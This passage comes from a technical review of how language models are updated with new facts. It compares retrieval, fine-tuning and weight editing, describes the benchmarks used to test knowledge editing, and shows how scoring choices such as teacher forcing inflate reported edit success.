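The model may still give the old answer even if the prompt contains only the right passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, following a classification by Xu and colleagues. They distinguish it from conflicts between passages and from inconsistencies within the weights, which appear when a model answers two phrasings of the same question differently.

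*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two early measurements of context-memory conflicts that seem to contradict each other. Models kept the answer from their weights 47 percent of the time in experiments by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the passage 96 percent of the time in experiments by Xie and colleagues. Longpre's team had replaced names in existing passages, while Xie's used fluent passages written to support the new answer. The paper attributes the gap to this difference in the quality of the evidence.

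*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) shows that the instructions matter too. The researchers first established what a model believed by asking it in several ways. They then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that boulders from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

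When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, conflicts between the passage and a model's own knowledge had little effect. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points with implausible passages. Another task required the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 percent of these questions correctly when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible.

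Because of this, a model will often accept a plausible update, such as a report that Mexico has a new president. But an outdated or false report can be just as plausible, and may override a correct answer in the weights. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more, which helped when the passage was the proper source and hurt when it was not.

Sun and colleagues also review a finding by Kortukov and colleagues that models were more likely to keep their old answer if it appeared anywhere in the passage. This matters for the running example because news about a new officeholder usually names the previous one, as in "Sheinbaum succeeded López Obrador". A developer who stores short facts could leave out the predecessor's name.

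Some researchers have tried to settle such conflicts by suppressing attention heads that seem to rely more on the weights than on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Li et al.) reports that a head can switch from relying on one to relying on the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to be reliable.

### Retrieval compared with training

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early comparison of retrieval with continued training on raw text. Its tests included 910 questions about current events. Retrieval consistently did better, both on new facts and on facts that were probably in the models' pretraining data. Continued training worked better when it included many variations of a fact, which fits the later results with rewritten sources.

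Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to multi-hop questions in January 2026. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in the United States in 2024, split them into 200-token pieces, and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write multiple-choice questions about each piece, producing more than 10,000 questions with four options each. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters whose training data ended before 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25.

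| Model | Unchanged | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Fine-tuning on questions did best, but the comparison favors it. Those models trained on questions from DeepSeek-R1 and were tested on questions from GPT-4 about the same events, so many of the tested facts had already appeared in training in a similar format. Practice with the format probably also helped. On an older set of science questions with eight options, where new facts matter little, the same kind of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 34–46 percent to 78–87 percent. A developer who has a new document but no questions about it should not expect the results in the last column.

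Yang and colleagues used a weak version of continued pretraining. They trained a small LoRA on the text without rewriting it. They also cut the text into 1,000-token chunks, but their settings limit training sequences to 300 tokens, so the models may have trained on less than half of the text.

The test was easier for retrieval than the term "multi-hop" suggests, because each question came from a single short piece of text, so one good chunk could supply every fact in the chain. Still, retrieval more than doubled accuracy on events after the cutoff in this comparison, without any training.

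### How much to memorize and how much to retrieve

A developer who trains a model from scratch can also decide which text to train on and which to keep for retrieval. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this choice with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and gave them searchable collections of up to 20 billion tokens. For each question, the software retrieved five chunks. The researchers fitted the results with

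$$L(N,D,R)=P(N,D)-C\,n^{-\delta}s^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta r)$$

$L$ is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and $P$ is the value of $L$ without retrieval. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the collection. In the formula, $n$ and $r$ are $N$ and $R$ in billions, and $s$ is $D/N$ divided by 10. The remaining letters are constants fitted for each test.

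Because of the logarithm, each addition to the collection helps less than the last. Singh and colleagues' fits put $\eta$ at its upper limit of 1 million, which makes the logarithm 13.8 for a collection of 1 billion tokens and 16.8 for one of 20 billion. Twenty times as much text therefore adds only 22 percent to the gain. The measured gains leveled off even faster. In the median case, a collection with one token per model parameter already gave 91 percent of the largest improvement observed.

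A positive $\delta$ means that smaller models gain more. On SimpleQA, $\delta$ is 0.81, so a model with a tenth of the parameters gains about 6.5 times as much, other terms being equal. This holds for the probability of the correct answer, but accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests showed the opposite pattern, with larger and more thoroughly trained models gaining more. Relevant text may raise the probability of several plausible options at once, and a stronger model is probably better at telling them apart.

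Singh and colleagues also let models retrieve text from their own training data. For models with at least 728 million parameters, this gave 72 to 92 percent of the gain from retrieving unseen text, which supports the view that models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

These findings are limited evidence about updating, because the collections were random samples of general web text and the tests did not ask about recent changes. A collection without a report on Mexico's 2024 election cannot supply the new president's name, however well it scores on average. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the two tests closest to looking up a single fact, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed, and only the probabilities improved.

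### What retrieval leaves out

Retrieval supplies text, but the model still has to reason from it. Singh and colleagues found that search queries containing hints of the answer helped on knowledge-heavy tests but changed little on others, where the limit seemed to be reasoning. A few retrieved chunks also cannot show a pattern spread across a thousand documents. Training on the documents may help with such connections, and the model trained with EntiGraph did slightly better than the original model even when both used retrieval.

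The system must also recognize when it needs to search. For example, a user may request an essay on Mexican energy policy without asking who the president is. If the system searches only for energy policy, the model may rely on its weights and still name López Obrador as president.

### The cost of each question

Unlike a weight edit, retrieval adds computation to every question. SERAC's search raised the time for an out-of-scope question only slightly, from 87 to 92 milliseconds. SCR calls the language model twice for each question, and MeLLo has the model write and check an answer at every step.

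Processing the retrieved text often takes more computation than finding it. Singh and colleagues retrieve five chunks of 900 tokens, which could fill the entire 4,096-token context of their models. For a 1-billion-parameter model, they estimate that processing this text takes about $1.0\times10^{13}$ operations. Embedding a question of 128 tokens takes another $2.0\times10^{12}$, because their embedding model has 8 billion parameters. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter and token, the 1-billion-parameter model could process the question alone with about $2.6\times10^{11}$ operations, so retrieval multiplies the work before the first word of the answer by nearly 50.

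Even so, retrieval for a million questions would add only about 2 percent to the computation spent on pretraining that model. A collection of 20 billion tokens also needs about 4 gigabytes of storage for the index and up to 80 for the text.

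## How the benchmarks are built

Researchers compare updating methods on benchmarks, which are collections of facts with test questions about each one. The choice of questions can greatly change the results. The ROME paper reports that editing GPT-2 XL with MEND barely changed accuracy on the unrelated questions in one benchmark, zsRE, from 24.2 to 24.1 percent. On another, CounterFact, locality, which measures whether edits leave unrelated facts unchanged, fell from 78.1 to 37.9 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from which unrelated facts each benchmark asks about.

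### zsRE and CounterFact

Levy and colleagues built zsRE in 2017 for relation extraction, the task of finding stated facts in text. Researchers working on knowledge editing adopted it in 2021. Each record contains a question with its answer, a rephrasing of that question and an unrelated question. In the version the ROME team used, the unrelated question is a random one from the rest of the set. The answers are true, and GPT-2 XL got 22.2 percent of them right before any edit.

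CounterFact's 21,919 false statements cover about 34 relations, such as a person's field of work. To make a record, the researchers took a true fact from Wikidata and replaced the answer with one that is true of another subject. The table shows parts of the record for Pierre Curie, who was a physicist.

| Part | Prompt | Wanted after the edit | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Pierre Curie's area of work is | medicine | Reliability |
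| Paraphrase (2 per record) | Pierre Curie's expertise is | medicine | Generalization |
| Neighboring fact (usually 10) | Robert A. Millikan's area of work is | physics | Locality |
| Open-ended prompt | My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who | text that fits a career in medicine | Consistency of longer text |

The neighboring subjects are people for whom the old answer is correct. After MEND changed Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrongly gave medicine as Millikan's field too.

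The record has no questions about other facts of Curie's life, such as his birthplace, or about what would follow if he had worked in medicine. RippleEdits and MQuAKE add questions about consequences, and QAEdit takes its facts from ordinary question-answering tests.

### Three sources of facts

False statements are practical as test edits because a model is unlikely to have learned them and no later event will make them true. But an edit that changes Curie's field from physics to medicine also conflicts with his Nobel Prize in Physics and his work on radioactivity, which the model has learned about too. Real changes rarely conflict with so much of what a model has learned. False statements also make awkward tests of portability, because questions such as which prize Curie would have won in medicine have no correct answer.

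Invented people, like the official Rosa Ibarra, do not appear in the pretraining data, so a correct answer about them must come from the update or from a guess. Researchers can also control how often each fact appears in training and how it is worded, as in the experiments with 100,000 invented biographies. However, the model has no old answer about an invented person to replace unless researchers first train it on one, as Zhao and Zhu did with invented people whose employers change. Biographies written from a few templates are also more regular than real text.

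Real changes, such as Sheinbaum's inauguration, are the ones developers have to handle. Researchers usually take them from Wikidata or the news. These changes are new only to models with an earlier knowledge cutoff, so a benchmark built from them becomes less useful with each generation of models unless someone keeps adding newer ones.

### Snapshots and daily news

TemporalWiki, which Jang, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to collect such changes automatically. It compares successive snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata. New or changed Wikipedia passages become the training text. The test comes from Wikidata, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Mexico, head of state, Claudia Sheinbaum). Triples that changed between snapshots test whether the model learned the change, and unchanged triples test whether it forgot anything. Models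 trained only on the differences predicted the test facts at least as well as models trained on the whole new snapshot, with one-twelfth of the computation. Some triples differ only because an editor corrected an error or added an older fact late. WikiBigEdit later collected Wikidata changes on a larger scale.

News-based question sets differ in whether and how they are updated. *OKBench* (2025) describes StreamingQA as covering 14 years of news without further updates. RealTime QA takes about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, and FreshQA relies on people to revise the answers to about 600 questions. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, which automates the whole process using language models. It uses six news articles for each day, three random and three on prominent topics.

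1. They summarize the new events in each article.
2. They write two true/false and two multiple-choice questions with answers.
3. They invent three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.
4. They give each question 0 to 2 points on seven principles, such as having a correct answer that nobody could have known before the article appeared. Questions with at least 13 of 14 points stay in.

The published experiments use 31,510 questions on events from January 2020 to December 2024. One asks which of four states will report the second known human case of bird flu in the US by March 2024. Average accuracy across eight models fell from 64.7 percent at the start of the period to 50.7 percent at the end on true/false questions, and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on multiple choice. The questions test prediction when the events happened after a model's cutoff, but they can test recall once the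 model has trained on later news. The study of six continually pretrained models used questions of this kind to test recall.

Most models also became less accurate over time when they were given the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated representations inside the models, but the questions may have changed too. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, although their cutoffs differ. That month is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which summarized the articles and filtered the questions for most of the period.

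### CRAFT

In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the CRAFT benchmark from published figures, so anyone can extend it by downloading newer ones. It contains 4,468 edits from China's monthly official statistics and 7,800 from the annual accounts of 390 Chinese companies. The edits come in pairs, and the questions are in Chinese. The table shows an item about the company Sanyou Medical, with amounts in units of 100 million yuan.

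| Part | Question | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| First edit | Total assets in 2024 | 23.07 |
| Second edit | Total liabilities in 2024 | 2.58 |
| Composite portability | Debt-to-asset ratio in 2024 | 11.2 percent |
| Alias portability | The edited questions, with "Total Assets" or "Total Liabilities" in English | 23.07 or 2.58 |
| Temporal locality | Total assets in 2023 | Same as before the edits |
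| Common-sense locality | A multiple-choice question about an unrelated passage | Same as before the edits |

The composite question requires both new facts and a division. In these examples the alias is the English name, so the alias test also measures how well a model handles mixed languages.

Tang and colleagues applied the edits one after another. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the monthly statistics. IKE puts the edit in the prompt along with worked examples. KEDAS, the team's own method, retrieves stored edits and uses a classifier to check whether they are relevant. If they are, it adds them to the prompt and switches on a LoRA trained to use them.

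| Method | Reliability | Temporal locality | Common-sense locality | Composite portability | Alias portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 47.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 47.6 |
| ROME | 21.6 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 21.6 |
| WISE | 47.5 | 29.7 | 81.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| IKE | 99.8 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 43.0 | 55.7 |
| KEDAS | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.2 | 62.2 |

IKE recalled nearly every new figure but changed most of the answers that should have stayed the same. KEDAS did well on everything except aliases. Its classifier had been trained on other CRAFT items, including temporal locality questions labeled as irrelevant, which gave it a large advantage. Even so, it scored only 62.5 on temporal locality for the company accounts.

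Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. The LoRA-trained model kept none of its common-sense answers, yet it scored 41.6 on questions that require arithmetic with two new figures, probably because the scoring gives partial credit for matching some digits. Since the models could give almost none of these statistics correctly before editing, a high score for temporal locality probably means that the edited model preserved its wrong answers.

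### UniEdit

CRAFT covers two narrow subjects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, aimed for breadth, with 311,142 records from 25 domains such as chemistry, law and sports science. Their source is Wikidata, with 29.9 million entities after cleaning. They sampled 30,000 entities per domain, giving each candidate $i$ a weight of

$$w_i=\frac{f_i}{1.05^{\,\psi_i}}$$

Here $f_i$ measures how well the entity fits the domain's keywords, and $\psi_i$ is its total similarity to the entities already chosen. A candidate with $\psi_i=20$ has its weight divided by about 2.7. This penalty keeps a domain such as astronomy from filling up with nearly identical asteroids.

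For each edit, software follows links in Wikidata to build chains of up to four facts, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 turns them into sentences. A chain that includes the edited fact tests "generality", which here combines generalization and portability. For example, one edit says the meteorite Alkali was found in Nevada, and the test asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where it was found. A chain without the edited fact tests locality, and it may share the edit's subject, relation or object. If the model lacks another fact in a chain, the testers temporarily edit that fact in too, so a failure is less likely to come from missing background knowledge.

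The table gives results for single edits to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

ROME and GRACE are marked correct on half of the generality questions, which is no better than the unedited model in the first row. The unedited model scores this high partly because, except on yes/no questions, an answer counts as correct if each of its tokens is among the model's five most probable. SERAC and IKE lead on generality, but SERAC was trained on other UniEdit records and IKE's prompt contained some of them. When Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on a single domain, its generality dropped considerably.

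### Facts the model already knew

The unedited model's 43.7 percent reliability is one example of a general problem. Benchmarks can include facts that a model already knows, which an update cannot teach it. Tang and colleagues tested five unedited models on questions from several benchmarks. The models correctly answered 22 to 52 percent of the zsRE questions and 35 to 76 percent of those in the part of MQuAKE that uses real changes. A method that did nothing would therefore score 76 percent on that part with Mistral 7B. Models probably already knew some of these facts when the benchmarks were built. Newer models learned others because their training data included reports of the events, and sometimes the benchmark files themselves.

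No model got more than 1.8 percent right on CRAFT. Tang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the benchmark's recent data and specialized subjects. The type of fact probably matters too. Some of the figures date from 2023, early enough that several of the tested models could have trained on them, but few models would memorize that China's money supply was 2,854,031.56 (in units of 100 million yuan) in July of that year.

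Facts that the model never knew also distort tests of whether it still remembers an old value after an update. In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues filtered AToKe, a benchmark of dated facts. They kept an item only if GPT-J answered every version of the question about the old fact correctly and every version about the new fact incorrectly. Of 8,819 items, 144 remained in one version of the benchmark and 112 in the other. On the 144 items, their editing method was 29.9 percent accurate on old facts, compared with 20.3 percent on the full set. Its accuracy on new facts was 91 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent on the full set.

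Such a filter makes the test fairer but much less precise. With 144 items, a score of 91 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points. Which items remain also depends on the model, so two models may be tested on different sets.

### Faulty questions, several right answers and guessing

To check the automatic filter for Daily Oracle's software-written questions, Dai and colleagues had four people rate 60 of them on the seven principles. The filter agreed with the raters' consensus on whether to keep a question 85 percent of the time. The raters agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. At least one published example should have failed the filter. It asks how many US states the path of the total solar eclipse on April 8, 2024, will cross, which astronomers could have answered years earlier.

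A question can also have more than one right answer. "Who was president of Mexico in 2024?" has two, because López Obrador left office at the end of September. A benchmark that stores only years cannot separate them. Zhao and colleagues therefore built MTKE, which gives dates to the year, month or day. They also collected alternative names for every answer. Some relations have several valid answers at any date. For example, UniEdit includes an edit that names David Allman as the discoverer of a type of immune cell, along with a locality question about Michael Cancro, whom Wikidata also credits with the discovery.

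With a fixed set of options, a model can be right by chance. If it guesses evenly whenever it does not know the answer, the share of questions it knows is

$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

where $a$ is its accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, 0.5 for true/false questions and 0.25 for four options. By this formula, the fall in Daily Oracle's average true/false accuracy from 64.7 to 50.7 percent corresponds to a fall in $k$ from 29 to about 1 percent. For multiple choice, $k$ falls only from 44 to 36 percent. The true/false estimate is too low, because some models refused to answer and refusals counted as errors. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 36 percent in 2024, well below chance. The multiple-choice estimate is probably too high, since the wrong options that a language model invents may be easy to rule out.

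### Damage that locality questions miss

A locality test samples a tiny part of a model's knowledge. If an update has changed a fraction $d$ of the model's answers, the probability that $n$ random questions reveal none of the damage is $(1-d)^n$. With $d=0.003$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is about 5 percent. So a model can score perfectly on 1,000 questions even if the update damaged 0.3 percent of its knowledge, which would be 30,000 facts in a model that stores 10 million. CounterFact is more likely to detect damage because its questions target the facts most likely to be affected, but it tests only one kind of neighbor.

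Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, look for wider damage without writing more questions. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, starts from 2,000 CounterFact prompts and adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, the relation or the whole prompt:

$$\tilde E=E+\Delta,\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\quad \sigma=0.3$$

$E$ contains the vectors that enter the first layer, and $\tilde E$ is the altered input. Three altered versions of each prompt give 6,000 test inputs. Most of them correspond to no actual text, so they have no correct answer. EVK-Bench instead runs each input through the model before and after editing and compares the final vectors at the last token:

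$$\text{stability}=\cos(h_{\text{pre}},h_{\text{post}})$$

A second score does the same with 5,000 ordinary text prompts from CounterFact. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL, reliability on CounterFact was 99.6 percent, while the two stability scores, multiplied by 100, were 67.7 and 75.6. For GPT-J, the stability scores were 87.1 and 83.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how robust editing methods are.

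The drift is real, but a similarity of 67.7 does not show how many answers changed and cannot be meaningfully compared with a reliability of 99.6. CounterFact's own locality questions are a better comparison. They rank the six tested editing methods in the same order as the noise test for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and in nearly the same order for Llama 3, so the noise test adds little for choosing a method. The noise level may also be too high. Causal tracing used a level of 0.025 to hide the subject from GPT-J. If the two papers measure noise on the same scale, EVK-Bench adds 12 times as much, and many of its inputs probably do not resemble any fact near the edited one.

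### The benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Source of facts | Size | Renews itself | Criteria covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | True facts in question form | 10,000 records in a common test set | No | Reliability, generalization, locality (random questions) |
| CounterFact | False statements based on Wikidata | 21,919 records | No | Reliability, generalization, locality (similar subjects) |
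| TemporalWiki | Differences between Wikipedia and Wikidata snapshots | Varies by snapshot | Can be rebuilt from new snapshots | Recall of changed facts and retention of unchanged ones, close to reliability and locality |
| MTKE | Dated facts from public databases | 6,873 and 6,347 items; 467 and 362 after filtering for GPT-J | No | Reliability, plus retention of the old dated fact |
| CRAFT | Chinese official statistics and company accounts | 12,268 edits | Yes, by running scripts on new data | Reliability, locality, portability |
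| UniEdit | Wikidata, 25 domains | 311,142 records | No, but the tools are public | All four, with generalization and portability in one score |
| Daily Oracle | Daily news | 31,510 questions by the end of 2024 | Yes, daily | None directly; accuracy by date of event |
| EVK-Bench | CounterFact prompts with added noise | 6,000 altered inputs and 5,000 text prompts | No | Locality only |

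## How scoring choices change an edit's measured success

A benchmark supplies questions, but testers must decide how the edited model will answer them and which answers count as correct. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, scored the same edits to Llama 2 7B Chat in two ways. With the scoring usual in editing research, six methods averaged 96.8 percent reliability. When the model answered freely, as it would for a user, the average was 38.5 percent.

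### QAEdit

The edits came from QAEdit, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from three ordinary question-answering tests. It has 19,249 questions: 3,610 from Natural Questions, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA. One question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. GPT-4 wrote a rephrasing of each question and identified its subject, which methods such as ROME need. The researchers edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, so no method got credit for facts the model already knew.

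The table gives reliability, in percent, on QAEdit for Llama 2 7B Chat. Each edit starts from the original weights. Fine-tuning here trains the feed-forward part of one layer.

| Method | Customary scoring | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |

The choice of scoring also changes the ranking. WISE drops from second place to fifth, and GRACE from third to last.

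QAEdit's questions explain only a small part of the drop in measured success. Across three models, average success was about 96 percent on each of zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit under customary scoring, but 43.8, 55.7 and 38.9 percent, respectively, when the models answered freely. In a similar test with free answers and a different model, He and colleagues measured 36 percent success for ROME on single zsRE edits.

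### Teacher forcing

Most of the customary scores rely on teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct preceding answer tokens while scoring each next token. For a prompt $x$ and a correct answer $y^*$ of $L$ tokens, the model's prediction at position $j$ is

$$\hat y_j=\arg\max_v P(v\mid x,\,y^*_{<j})$$

and the score is the share of predictions that match:

$$\text{match ratio}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[\hat y_j=y^*_j]$$

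When a model answers freely, its own earlier tokens $\hat y_{<j}$ take the place of $y^*_{<j}$.

Yang and colleagues use the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy" to show how a model can score higher when the tester supplies the correct word after each mistake. The right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", five tokens if each word counts as one. The model first predicts "Beyoncé", which is wrong. The tester then gives it "BC", and it correctly predicts "Jean". It misses the next word, but once given "and", it correctly predicts "Toby" and "Gad". It therefore scores 3/5. Without this help, the same model answers "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong.

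Teacher forcing is convenient because a single pass through the model yields all the predictions, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. Yang and colleagues found it in the published test code for ROME and IKE, and later projects adopted it. EasyEdit, a widely used model-editing package, also relied on it until their study and now offers both kinds of scoring.

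### Four choices, one at a time

Customary scoring and free answering differ in the prompt, the use of teacher forcing, where the output ends and how correctness is measured. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the question alone and the second is for the question preceded by the instruction "Please answer the question". Each row changes one thing from the row above.

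| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 100.0 / 93.7 | 98.5 / 93.0 | 96.5 / 90.7 | 99.8 / 41.2 | 90.8 / 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut at the right answer's length, matching tokens | 100.0 / 80.0 | 96.7 / 85.1 | 92.9 / 78.6 | 99.6 / 3.6 | 76.5 / 59.2 |
| The same, with a language model as judge | 100.0 / 75.1 | 95.4 / 78.3 | 88.6 / 70.4 | 99.2 / 0.3 | 70.0 / 48.2 |
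| The same judge, no cut | 20.2 / 52.8 | 47.8 / 55.6 | 46.1 / 52.9 | 30.1 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 10.8 |

Editing papers usually test a model with the exact prompt used for the edit. Adding a short instruction lowers every score in the first row, but only GRACE's falls sharply, probably because the added words move most questions outside the radius of its stored keys. GRACE still scores 41.2 percent, which is probably what the unedited model would score with teacher forcing, since GRACE's score drops to 3.6 percent with free generation.

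Removing teacher forcing makes little difference when the prompt is the bare question, except with WISE. When the prompt includes the instruction, average success over the five methods falls from 80 to 61 percent, because a wrong first token now causes errors in the rest of the answer.

Token matching, which gives credit for parts of an answer, inflates scores a little. For the bare question, ROME gets 96.7 percent by token matching, 95.4 percent from the judge and 90.3 percent when the whole answer must match exactly. The inflation can be larger for long answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the gap between producing some of the right tokens and producing the complete answer widens with the answer's length. Its examples include "trance" and "dance", which share their second token, so a model that gives one instead of the other gets half credit.

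The largest drop comes when the output is no longer cut at the reference answer's length and generation instead runs until a period, a line break or the model's own end-of-text marker. When the prompt is the bare question, fine-tuning falls from 100.0 to 20.2 percent and ROME from 95.4 to 47.8. When the prompt includes the instruction, the loss is smaller, about 20 points on average, and roughly equal to the loss from removing teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but they count cutting the output as part of it, since teacher forcing also reveals the answer's length.

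### An answer that never ends

When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one of the edited models correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but then repeated the name over and over.

If each word counts as one token, customary scoring compares only the first three tokens, which all match, so the score is 1. Free scoring passes the whole output to GPT-4o-mini with instructions to mark repeated answers as incorrect, so the score is 0. The model produces the new fact in both cases, so whether the edit succeeded depends on whether the tester is measuring what the model knows or how usable its answer would be to a user.

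*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses different rules to judge unedited models. The judge must consider only the requested fact and may accept it anywhere in the text. The Röntgen answer would probably pass under those rules.

Scoring should still take into account the text after the first correct words, because it can reveal a real failure of the edit. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another edited model began with the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a model that first states the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from its old knowledge.

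Yang and colleagues give examples of repetition, irrelevant additions and false additions, but no count of each. With the instruction, ROME's output began with the right answer for 78.3 percent of questions, and the judge accepted the full output for 55.6 percent. The share of questions for which the model had usefully learned the fact probably lies between these figures. It could be slightly higher than 78.3 percent, because when the output is cut, a correct answer that starts with other words, such as "The winner was Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen," is also counted as wrong.

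Part of the trouble is that earlier editing code left the end-of-text marker out of the target answer, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a follow-up with the same lead author. Without the marker, an edit raises the probability of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but doesn't teach the model to stop after it. The follow-up adds the marker for every method.

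The two papers give mixed evidence on how much this helps. After 1,000 zsRE edits made one at a time, fine-tuning scored 1.3 percent on Llama 3 8B in the first paper and 75.3 percent in the second. On Mistral 7B, it scored 46.5 percent in the first and 41.1 percent in the second. The second paper used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which may explain much of the improvement on that model.

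### After 1,000 edits

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in each of three models. When the models answered freely, fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent success. The paper reports an average of 9.3 percent for the other methods, but its detailed results show that this figure includes fine-tuning. Without it, the average is about 2.8 percent.

Fine-tuning's lead came with low locality, between 0.4 and 20.4 percent depending on the model. GRACE had perfect locality but a reliability of about 2 percent, so it left the models almost unchanged.

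Scoring explains less of the failure here than it does for single edits. Even with teacher forcing, ROME scored only 3 to 11 percent and MEND scored 0, so these methods had badly damaged the models. Fine-tuning, by contrast, would have scored 95 percent under the usual scoring.

Grouping the edits into batches did not make any method work well. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT did best when it edited all 1,000 facts at once and fine-tuning did best with one fact at a time, but neither reached 30 percent. When MEMIT edited 100 facts in five batches, reliability on the first batch started high, but much of it was lost as later batches were added.

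### How far the results carry

The study covers models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and methods that change weights or add modules, but not methods that put the new fact in the prompt. Its figures also vary more than they should. ROME scores 55.6 percent with the instruction in the last row of the table above, but scored 69.1 percent on what looks like the same test with the full set of 10,467 questions. With 3,000 questions, chance would account for a difference of about 2 points.

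The settings greatly affect the results, at least for fine-tuning. Editing code usually trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead trained on all 1,000 zsRE facts in repeated passes, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Reliability with free answers rose from 75.3 to 99.7 percent on Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 41.1 to 100 percent on Mistral 7B. This method requires keeping the earlier edits and training on them again whenever new ones arrive. Still, it shows that the 40.5 percent in the first study resulted from the way the model was fine-tuned rather than from a limit of fine-tuning itself.

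A version that also chooses which layer to train reached at least 98.6 percent on Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Generalization fell from 83 percent in the smallest model to between 65 and 68 percent in the largest. These results don't show how ROME or WISE would perform at that size.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used zsRE questions to score edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct in three ways. RLEdit is a trained editor in the tradition of MEND, and UltraEdit calculates its weight changes without training an editor. The table gives reliability in percent.

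| Model | Teacher forcing | Free answer, exact match | Free answer, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

A judge that accepts synonyms should pass at least as many answers as exact matching. It does for AlphaEdit but passes far fewer for RLEdit, perhaps because it also penalizes text that follows the answer. Gu and colleagues point out that most target answers have fewer than five tokens, while judges often read outputs of up to 512 tokens, and argue that this difference in length biases the judgment.

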